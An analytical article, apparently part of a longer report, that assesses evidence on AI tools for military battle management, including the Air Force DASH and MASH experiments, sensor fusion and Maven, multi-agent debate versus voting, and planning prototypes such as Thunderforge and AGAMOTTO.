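When a person checks three options, cutting the software's generation time from eight seconds to one would save only seven seconds out of more than six minutes. Even if the software took no time, the gain would be at most 2.7-fold. Making each option quicker to check, or the first option more reliable, would help far more.

The comparison may understate the software's advantage, because a commander might also want somebody to check the plans that people write. Two minutes of checking for each of the three human plans would bring the manual total to 22 minutes, making the software 3.6 times faster. The right figure is probably between 2.6 and 3.6, because people who build a plan by hand check some of it as they go. Five battle managers sharing the work could check ten options in about four minutes, but the software was supposed to save that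 time with only one person.

The 6,000 solutions came to 300 per problem, and at two minutes each, a person would need ten hours to check those 300. The tools ranked their recommendations so that nobody had to check them all. But if the battle manager reads only the top three, the other 297 matter only if choosing from a larger set improved the top three. A commander therefore needs to know how often the highest-ranked option is viable, and the published results for DASH-2 do not include that number.

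### DASH-3, autumn 2025

The third event moved on to full courses of action. Each tool started with a weapon matched to a target and had to add the route, refuelling, jamming and whatever else the operation needed. Six companies and a military team took part, with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically needed around 19 minutes to generate options, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard. The release also describes the software as "up to 90% faster". A 90% reduction from 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, not less than one, so that figure may refer to something other than option generation alone.

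If the 97% viability rate held in real operations, it would matter more than the speed, because a battle manager would usually have to check only one option. If each check took two minutes, finding a viable plan would take about three minutes, most of it spent checking.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The problems were deliberately outside the operators' normal training. Most operators knew air operations, but they had to protect a drifting Navy ship or investigate a strange electromagnetic signal, under pressure and within an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data they knew.

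Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well each missile and jammer works. People forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools kept all of it. This is a real advantage of software, since a war would also present staffs with unfamiliar problems. But the 48% comes from stressed people working from new material, and an experienced crew on a familiar task might do much better.

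The best tool also relied on preparation by its developers, who had put all the data into a consistent format, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The "under a minute" figure excludes the time this took. In an operation, somebody would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever the guidance or the available forces changed.

Comparing the best tool with typical people also favours the software. If all seven tools were equally good, 80% of their plans were viable, and assessors scored 20 plans from each, the highest-scoring tool would reach about 91% on average by luck alone. The Air Force has not published how many plans it scored or how the other tools did, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it probably cannot explain most of the 49-point gap. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the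 average tool with the average crew, and hide from assessors which plans came from software.

The software largely did not have to account for weather, which had caused errors in earlier tests. Because of limits in the simulation, the organisers introduced weather by hand through "white carding", in which a person announces an event such as a closed airfield. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the best tool would avoid errors such as recommending an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Finney said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that weather is an important input and may be difficult to code for.

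The organisers saw no hallucinations (outputs the software made up), which is a good result for tools built in two weeks. The verified data tables probably helped. But a plan can get every fact right and still need work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and valued them as a starting point. Any comparison with the 19 minutes should include the time a person spends on the remaining 20%. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

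### MASH and the 2026 DASH event

In May 2026, the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH that connected the three decisions from the earlier events. One tool identified what a force could do about a target, a second ranked the weapons and a third built the courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the three tools in each run came from different companies, and that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

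MASH comes closer than the earlier events to measuring finished work. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, says that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes per task. The gain is large but far smaller than 120-fold or 400-fold, even though the tool covered three decisions instead of one. It is about what the checking calculation gives for a battle manager who stops at the first viable option. The match may be a coincidence, because the tasks differed and nobody has published how the team spent its ten minutes.

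Sochia's comparison comes from one team, which had a week of practice in between. The developers also kept changing the tools in response to the operators' comments. The laboratory's lead for MASH saw the number and quality of the plans rise sharply in the second week. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that the "initial trends" resembled the earlier results.

Connecting tools also lets errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. At 97% each, all three are right 91% of the time. Accuracy could be higher than this if a later tool corrects an earlier one's mistake. It could also be lower, because two sensible outputs might conflict when somebody combines them, a risk that Richard and colleagues describe. The Air Force has not released an accuracy figure for the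 whole chain, so the actual effect is not publicly known.

The next DASH event took place in July 2026, and the U.S. Air Force reported on it in September. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* reports that a Space Force member led the crew and that the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. According to a photo caption in the release, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and to generate courses of action quickly. Software measured each run as it happened, so operators and developers could compare the baseline with the results from each tool. The release gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

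Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. These are more like the decisions commanders find hard, but they are also more difficult to score. Assessors can agree that an aircraft lacks the fuel for a route, but may well disagree about whether the commander should have risked sending it.

### Missing data and changing software

The Air Force does not appear to have published a technical report or dataset for any of these events. The 2025 request to companies said the results would go to government stakeholders, and nearly all the public figures come from press releases or from officers who run the programme. That is no reason to think the figures are false, and officials themselves disclosed many of the weaknesses, including the unfamiliar problems and the options that would not have worked. But outsiders cannot tell how many problems each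 team faced, how much the crews differed, how long people spent checking, or what happened with the tools that did less well.

Finney said the organisers wanted to show that the process had improved, not that one company's product was better than another's, which is a more limited purpose than some headlines suggest. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, distinguished the events from tests, which people enter "expecting to pass". The Air Force can reasonably use such experiments to decide which tools are worth developing, but before using a tool in combat it would need evidence about that particular tool, with real data and trained crews. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, has separately recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in joint command and control and measure their progress.

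Even good test data may stop applying once the software is in use. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing and evaluating military AI and argue that most of them assume a stable system. Tools built from AI agents can remember earlier sessions, choose their own sources of information and connect to new databases, so the system a commander uses may differ from the one testers evaluated. The argument is mainly theoretical, since they ran no tests of their own, but DASH-2 illustrates how much a software change can affect results. One change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, and a bad update could presumably lower it again.

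## What can fast sensor fusion deliver, and where does it go wrong?

The DASH tools started from something that a force had already found. Sensor fusion does the work before that point. For the warship with an unidentified aircraft approaching, the software would work roughly as follows:

1. **Detect.** The software picks possible objects out of the raw data, such as a radar echo or a source of heat.
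2. **Match.** It works out which reports concern the same object. If the aircraft flies at 250 metres per second and the radar last saw it four seconds ago, the next report should come from about a kilometre further on. A report from 20 km away probably belongs to something else.
3. **Update the position.** It averages the matching measurements and gives more weight to the precise ones. Suppose the ship's radar, with a typical error of 100 metres, puts the aircraft 40 km away, and another sensor, with a typical error of 200 metres, puts it at 40.3 km. The weights depend on the square of the error, so the radar counts four times as much. The merged estimate is 40.06 km, with a typical error of about 90 metres, which is better than either sensor alone.
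4. **Update the identity.** It raises or lowers the probability that the aircraft is hostile.
5. **Rank.** It orders the contacts by threat, using the updated positions and probabilities.
6. **Display.** It puts the labelled tracks on the screen, and the cycle starts again.

If an airliner and a fighter cross paths, the software may swap their tracks when it matches the reports, giving the airliner the fighter's label. Later radar measurements will make the airliner's position more precise but won't correct the label.

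### Bayes' rule and double counting

The standard way to update an identity is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sensor gives a particular report for a hostile aircraft than for a harmless one. If a sensor reports "hostile" for 80% of hostile aircraft and 8% of harmless ones, the ratio is 10 to 1.

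Suppose one in 100 contacts in these waters is hostile, so the odds start at 1 to 99. One sensor's reading is 10 times as likely if the contact is hostile as if it is not, and the reading from a second, independent sensor is 8 times as likely.

| Evidence | Odds that the aircraft is hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One sensor, 10 to 1 | 10 to 99 | About 9% |
| Both sensors, independent | 80 to 99 | About 45% |
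| Both reports, but one only repeats the other | 10 to 99 | About 9% |

Even after two independent reports of "hostile", the aircraft is slightly more likely to be harmless, because harmless aircraft are so common. Out of 10,000 contacts, 100 are hostile and 9,900 are harmless. A sensor that is ten times as likely to flag a hostile aircraft as a harmless one flags 80 of the hostile aircraft and 792 of the harmless ones.

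The starting estimate of how many contacts are hostile matters as much as the sensors. The same two reports would imply about a 90% chance that a contact is hostile if one in ten were hostile, but about 7% if one in 1,000 were. Someone has to choose the starting estimate from intelligence and experience, and it may change overnight when a war begins.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose another ship receives the first sensor's track over a data link and sends it back as its own report. Nobody has looked at the aircraft a second time, so the probability should stay at 9%, but software that treats the repeat as new evidence will show 45%. This mistake, called double counting, is hard to spot on a screen because agreement between two sources is normally a good reason for confidence.

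Reports can also overlap in part. Two cameras may watch the aircraft from different places but use recognition software trained on the same pictures, so the same unusual paint scheme could fool both. The correct probability then lies somewhere between 9% and 45%. Software can avoid counting shared evidence twice by recording where each report came from and giving less weight to related ones. But if it wrongly discounts an independent sensor, it will show the crew a 9% chance that the aircraft is an attacker when the correct figure is 45%.

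### The Maven Smart System

The main fielded example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, describes five people watching drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said in September that the system had passed 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January.

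According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added many more. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The user can then select a target and compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. An algorithm ranks these options. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

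Displaying 179 sources on one map does not combine them into a single probability. In Pigman (2026), *AI at war*, Aalok Mehta of CSIS calls Maven "essentially an overlay", but it is not publicly clear how much of the evidence Maven weighs itself and how much it leaves to the user. A person who combines evidence by eye can also double count, for example by treating two labels on a building as confirmation when both came from the same satellite image. The number of sources is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent observations supporting a target.

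Bateman and Manson explain that large language models, which came later, speed up the steps around finding targets in images but do not find the targets themselves. CSIS describes analysts using them to question the system in ordinary language, search documents and draft courses of action. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that they can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time, such as vehicles that return to one building every night. This is closer to sensemaking than labelling a truck is, but it creates a new way to count the same evidence twice. If a model summarises ten reports and somebody files the summary as an eleventh, the next search may count it as new evidence.

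An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it had language models. Neither account includes an error rate. Both rest on Manson's reporting, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

Those figures date from when Anthropic's Claude was the system's language model. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, after a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon planned to move its classified work to other models by October 2026. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that month that the replacement had already happened and had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced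 Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar is well placed to know, but his company sells the system. Whether or not he is right, the speed figures may no longer apply.

### Scarlet Dragon and the NATO version

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

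If the two groups did the same work, this is a hundredfold saving in staff. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it includes no times or error rates for either. The figure of 20 people also excludes outside help. At least 21 companies helped build the software, and developers worked alongside the soldiers. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and visited one exercise, aiming to explain how the Army built Maven, not to test it. The saving in labour is probably real and large, but this evidence is too weak to support "a hundred times more efficient".

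The corps' leaders wanted to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. At that rate, one person working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and twenty people sharing the work would each have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else.

NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System, which reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Some accounts date the announcement to August, when the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) appeared. The system can run on NATO's classified network and work with different AI models, including models from Meta and the French company Mistral. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that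 a team of eight connected 15 existing systems to it in less than a year. It had more than 10,000 users by the time AFCEA published *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

"Fully operational" here means that the system met the requirements of NATO's military command and passed its security review, so a commander cannot infer from that status how often the labels on the screen are right.

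### How accurate is the detection?

Most articles still quote old accuracy figures for Maven. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Developers have had more than two years to improve the models since then, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's accuracy today.

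The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took charge of Maven's computer vision in 2022, now has a formal process for judging the accuracy and reliability of such models. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, one of Maven's models has passed it. Someone in government therefore probably knows the current accuracy, but outsiders can only say that it is likely higher than in 2024.

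Even with its lower score in 2024, the software could still be useful. Suppose the percentages mean the share of targets found, and analysts have time to review a tenth of the footage. They will find 84% of the targets in that tenth, or about 8% of all targets. Software that reviews all the footage and finds 60% of the targets will find about seven times as many. As an example of how short analysts' time is, the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

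A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many false alarms detection software raises. Suppose a million image segments contain 100 missile launchers. The software finds 60 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other segments, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. This greatly reduces the work of an analyst who checks every flag, from a million segments to about 1,060, but a commander who treated the flags as a target list would be wrong about 94% of the time.

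Fusion also depends on how well the software's confidence ratings match its accuracy. In 2021, an Air Force general said that an experimental targeting AI had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. A fusion program that used this rating uncorrected would assume odds of 9 to 1 in favour when the true odds were 3 to 1 against, an error by a factor of 27. The general attributed the problem to training on the wrong data. Testers can often correct such overconfidence by comparing past ratings with results, but the correction holds only while conditions stay similar.

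### Old records, camouflage and weather

Fusion software gets much of its starting information from databases, and a record can go out of date without anything on the screen changing. Suppose a database lists a building as a military headquarters with 95% probability, but the building has since become a school. A new drone picture shows the same walls and roof. It would show them in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1 and the probability stays at 95%. The picture may even make things worse, because the record now looks recently checked. Only evidence that would differ between a headquarters and a school, such as children arriving in the morning, could correct the estimate. Preliminary findings point to outdated intelligence of this kind in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

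One remedy is to lower the confidence in a record as it ages. If one building in 20 changes its use each year, about 60% of correct entries are still correct after ten years. A display that showed 60% instead of 95% would give an officer a reason to look again. Software can also keep a record out of targeting. According to AFCEA, NATO's version lets a country tag an image "not for targeting", which keeps it off the screens people use to choose targets. A similar tag could hold back old entries until somebody has checked them.

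Camouflage mostly causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are hidden, though it works well on targets in the open. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, adds that opponents keep modifying their equipment, so a model trained on a fixed set of pictures soon becomes outdated. Telling a tank from a truck may be enough for an intelligence summary, but targeting may require telling one type of tank from another, and good training pictures for that are much harder to obtain.

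A decoy is worse for fusion than a camouflage net over a tank, because it can produce matching false readings from different sensors. A dummy launcher with a heater inside resembles a real one in both ordinary and infrared images. If the software multiplies the two ratios, it makes the same error as with a relayed report, but this time the enemy has caused the error deliberately. The best protection is a sensor that the decoy's builder did not plan for, such as a receiver that detects radio signals from a real launcher.

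Bad weather can also affect several sensors at once, since cloud blocks both ordinary and infrared cameras. Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve them. Bateman and Manson describe a harder case from 2022, when the models that Americans used to help Ukraine had not learned to deal with snow or tanks. Engineers retrained them overnight, partly on pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv. The problem was fixable only because soldiers noticed it and could reach the engineers.

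An empty screen is especially easy to misread in bad weather. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a valley contains a launcher, and the software never raises false alarms. If the software finds 60% of launchers in clear weather, an empty screen lowers the chance to 29%. If it finds only 30% in snow, an empty screen lowers the chance to just 41%. The two screens look the same unless the display also shows how well the sensors can detect launchers in the current conditions.

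### Conflicts that the display hides

Combining evidence into one number can remove information that the commander needs. Suppose an aircraft starts with a 1% probability of being hostile. The ship's radar data then favour "hostile" by 10 to 1 because of how the aircraft is flying, while the aircraft's transponder signal favours "airliner" by 10 to 1. The two ratios cancel out, and the probability returns to 1%, the same as for an aircraft that no sensor has examined. The crew should point sensors at the unexamined aircraft, but when the evidence conflicts they should find out whether the transponder signal is false or the radar track is wrong.

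Won Yi, a former South Korean army officer who now works on command software, argues in vulpesetleo's *The Kill Chain Has a Thinking Problem* that fusion systems tend to resolve conflicts without showing them to the user. Yi is mainly concerned about conflicts between obligations. A model may predict that a target is about to move, which is a reason to act now, while the rules of engagement still require positive identification. More data about the target's speed will not resolve this, because somebody with authority has to decide which consideration comes first. Yi wants software to keep the conflict visible, show the downsides of each choice and name the person with the authority to decide.

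The essay argues from experience and contains no test results. It also leaves a practical difficulty, because sensors constantly disagree about small things and a crew watching 40 tracks could not read a warning about each one. A reasonable compromise is to flag a disagreement only when it could change the decision. For example, the captain needs a warning if trusting the radar would mean sending a fighter and trusting the transponder would mean doing nothing, but the warning can come later if both would lead to a radio call.

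Maven's users can switch between kinds of sensor without leaving the program, which makes it easier to investigate a doubt. It is not publicly known whether the system alerts them to conflicting sensor data that they have not noticed. Training also matters. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty, so two officers could treat the same "70% hostile" quite differently.

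### Does fusion free people to think?

Defenders of fusion reply that people also overlook conflicts and old records, especially when they spend the day collecting data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering information and 3% analysing it. Pierson compares the new arrangement to radiology, where software screens the scans first and a doctor makes the diagnosis. On this view, fast fusion gives commanders more time to deliberate.

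The gathering has probably become faster. In 2025 the agency's director said that one targeting cell's work, from detection to engagement, took minutes rather than hours in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Analysts also sorted through 40% more imagery in a year using computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. But neither figure shows that anyone spent the time saved on judgement, and the second suggests that at least some of it went into looking at more images. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but offers no measurements to support this.

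How the saved time is used depends on how many targets the commander asks for. Taken literally, Cukor's percentages mean that an analyst who prepares six targets in a ten-hour day spends 97 minutes gathering information on each target and three minutes analyzing it. If software cuts the gathering time by 90%, gathering takes just under ten minutes per target.

| Targets per day | Time left to analyse each one |
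|---|---|
| 6, without the software | 3 minutes |
| 6, with the software | 90 minutes |
| 47, with the software | 3 minutes |
| 60, with the software | 18 seconds |

The commander could ask for almost eight times as many targets without reducing the time the analyst has to think about each. If the commander asks for more than that, the analyst has less time to think about each target than before the software arrived, even though gathering the information is ten times faster. Manson's account in GZERO Media suggests that this may already be happening, since the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. This is a reporter's judgement, not a measurement, but the Pentagon could test it by recording how many minutes analysts spend on each target and how often a later check finds a mistake.

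## What does deliberation by several AI agents add, and what does it cost in time?

However good the picture, somebody still has to work out what to do about it. Deliberative multi-agent reasoning splits that work among AI agents, each with instructions for one role and sometimes with its own data and tools. For the convoy in the strait, the roles might be:

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Planner | Draft the routes, timings and escorts |
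| Intelligence | Say where the missile launchers probably are, and how good the evidence is |
| Logistics | Check fuel, ammunition and refuelling |
| Legal | Check the rules of engagement and the danger to civilian ships |
| Opposing force | Work out how the missile crews would respond |
| Critic | Look for gaps and unsupported assumptions |

The planner drafts three courses of action. The other five agents comment on the drafts and the planner revises them, over one or more rounds. A simulation then runs each plan many times against an enemy. The software ranks the plans, for example by how many ships get through, and shows the commander the ranking with the main objections to each plan.

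Tran and Kiela (2026) tested five other designs in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. In one, called "sequential", each agent does one step and passes its result to the next. In "debate", two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers. In an "ensemble", several agents answer separately and a judge picks the best answer.

### How the delays add up

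Steps in sequence add their latencies, while agents that can work at the same time cost only as much time as the slowest of them. For the convoy system:

*total time = rounds × (drafting + slowest reviewer) + final revision + simulation + ranking*

Suppose drafting or revising takes 40 seconds, and the five reviewers take 15, 20, 25, 30 and 45 seconds. The simulation takes 60 seconds and the ranking takes 10 seconds.

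| Arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|
| One round, reviewers in parallel | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Two rounds, reviewers in parallel | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| Three rounds, reviewers in parallel | 6 minutes 5 seconds |
| Two rounds, reviewers one after another | 7 minutes 40 seconds |

A sixth reviewer that needs 35 seconds adds no time, while another round adds 85 seconds. None of these arrangements is fast enough for a captain with a minute to decide, but a headquarters with a day could run dozens of rounds.

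Running agents in parallel avoids extra delay only if there are enough computers. A large data centre can run five agents at once, but on a ship with a single graphics card they share one processor and slow each other down. Having more agents also makes it more likely that one of them is slow. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of taking more than a minute, at least one of five will do so 41% of the time. The software could proceed without the late reviewer, but it might then lack the legal review.

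Debate also gets slower as it goes on, because the agents have to read what the others wrote. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, measured this on 23 small open models. A debate between three agents over three rounds, which produces nine answers, took 1.6 times as long as drawing nine separate answers from the same model and required processing 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Long transcripts sometimes exceeded the amount of text a model can take in, without any warning, which made debate look worse than it was until the researchers corrected the problem.

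### Does debate beat a vote?

Debate between AI agents usually does better than a single answer from one model, but it also uses far more computing. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same amount of computing, for example by having one model answer the question nine times and taking the most common answer.

Debate has little or no advantage over voting in most recent tests. Ferreira and colleagues found that average accuracy over four sets of questions was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) had already concluded that voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses that mostly cancel out.

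The main evidence on the other side comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1, an older open model from Meta, on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time, voting reached 68.7% and debate 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents, in which several models draft answers and others merge the drafts, reached 71.4%. With that many questions, each score has a margin of error of almost three points, so debate's lead over voting could be chance. The lead of mixture-of-agents is more convincing, though still small.

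A single agent can also use the extra computing to think for longer. Tran and Kiela gave one agent and several multi-agent designs equal reasoning budgets on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and debate 38%. With 100, too few for useful reasoning, debate led by 37% to 29%. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one model told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% on hard general questions using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. But on hard arithmetic, the same model scored 43.5% when working carefully alone and 58.8% in debate. Agents that repeatedly corrected their own work without seeing each other's did slightly better, at 61%.

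Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason for the single agent's strong performance. The messages that agents pass to each other cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material they came from. An agent that used all of that material perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team working from summaries. Real models don't use long, messy material perfectly, and the theory allows a team to do better when a single agent fails to keep track of it. This exception may matter a great deal to a military staff, whose planning documents are often long, incomplete and contradictory.

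For a commander short of time, the most useful finding may be that nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from the first exchange. In a test of ten mixed teams, Ferreira and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the agents read each other's answers once, then stayed flat through five rounds. Wunderlich and colleagues likewise recommend adding agents before adding rounds. In the convoy example, stopping after one round instead of two would save 85 seconds and probably lose little accuracy.

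These experiments used questions with one right answer, and mostly small or older models. A staff cannot take a majority vote on ten convoy plans, because no two will be the same. The nearest equivalent is to have the planner write ten drafts separately and let a judge choose one, as in the ensemble design. Criticism may also help more with a plan than with an exam question, because a reviewer can repair one part and leave the rest. These results are a good reason to demand an equal-budget comparison from anyone selling a multi-agent planner, but they cannot show how that comparison would turn out.

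### Why agents make the same mistakes

Voting and debate both work best when agents make different mistakes. If five agents are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent, when they always fail on the same questions.

Agents that run on the same model have learned from the same data and have the same gaps. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain missile cannot be fired at night, the planner, the critic and the opposing force will probably all share that error. Treating their agreement as independent confirmation would then be like fusion software counting a relayed radar track twice.

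Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models also had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

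The loss from shared errors can be calculated. If *r* is the correlation between any two models' errors, the average of *n* estimates is worth

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 on rough numerical estimates, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, did find a somewhat higher correlation within families, at 0.53 against 0.46 on one mix of questions. Buying from several vendors may therefore help a little, but it is no guarantee of independent advice.

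Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations predicted. Voting could not have solved those 17, because no model had given the right answer. A debate could in principle do better by producing an answer that none of the agents started with.

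### Roles, tools and a simulated enemy

Telling a model to play a different character does not give it new knowledge. Ferreira and colleagues found that assigned personas reduced the accuracy of small models, even when the personas were nearly identical. Their personas were deliberately odd, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so the finding is weak evidence about a logistics agent with a real fuel table. It does suggest that the data an agent has matters more than the role it is assigned.

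In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with military roles in a simulated fight between aircraft and ground defences. One agent looked for routes, another assessed the situation and a third coordinated the attack. Their plans succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 72% when a single model wrote the plan in one step. Some of that gain could come from the extra computing, since the single model had only one attempt. When the researchers removed the route-finding agent, success fell to 65%, so a badly chosen pair of agents can do worse than a single model.

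Simulating the plans revealed errors that reading them did not. A language model ranked one of seven plans fourth, but in the simulation that plan led the aircraft into heavy fire and came sixth. Human experts also ranked it sixth, and their overall ranking was closer to the simulation's than the language model's was. The results also depended heavily on how the enemy was simulated. In the easier scenario, every plan by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded when a language model controlled the defence, but 48% succeeded when the defence used software trained to predict the aircraft's movements. Plans that succeed against a language model may therefore fail against a competent enemy. All of these results depend on the researchers' own two-dimensional simulator, which may be wrong in ways that favour some plans.

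### From COA-GPT to Thunderforge

Early military planning tools based on language models emphasized speed. COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich presented in 2024, takes a mission description as text or images. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), it uses military doctrine supplied with the request and returns courses of action within seconds. As with the DASH tools, that time does not include checking the draft.

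Thunderforge is a more ambitious American project for headquarters that plan whole theatres of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, awarded it in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Language models were to read large amounts of operational data and draft plans and orders, and agents were to wargame the courses of action automatically. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The announcements Drinkall quotes give these aims but no measurements of how long a plan takes or how good it is.

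Whether software can also plan for a small unit with only a few hours is the question behind AGAMOTTO.

### AGAMOTTO's six hours

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, meant for squad and platoon leaders who must turn orders from above into plans with little help. Its agents use reinforcement learning instead of debate, learning by trying actions in a simulation and repeating those that earn points.

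The leader marks friendly and enemy positions in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map program that American forces already use. AGAMOTTO copies them into a simulation of the real terrain. The test took place in a digital version of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. A squad of about ten soldiers had to find and destroy an enemy squad of the same size. Neither side had vehicles, artillery or aircraft.

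Corbett ran everything on one desktop computer with a single RTX 5090 graphics card, at a cost of about $4,000 to $5,000, because a small unit may have no connection to a data centre. Results had to arrive within six hours to be useful. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed, but early attempts still took more than eight hours. Five later runs, each with different learning settings, finished in time:

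| Training run | Hours | Average points | Enemies killed per attempt | Own losses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.8 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 2.6 | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller learning steps | 3.5 | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter learning horizon | 3.5 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual deaths | 3.5 | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

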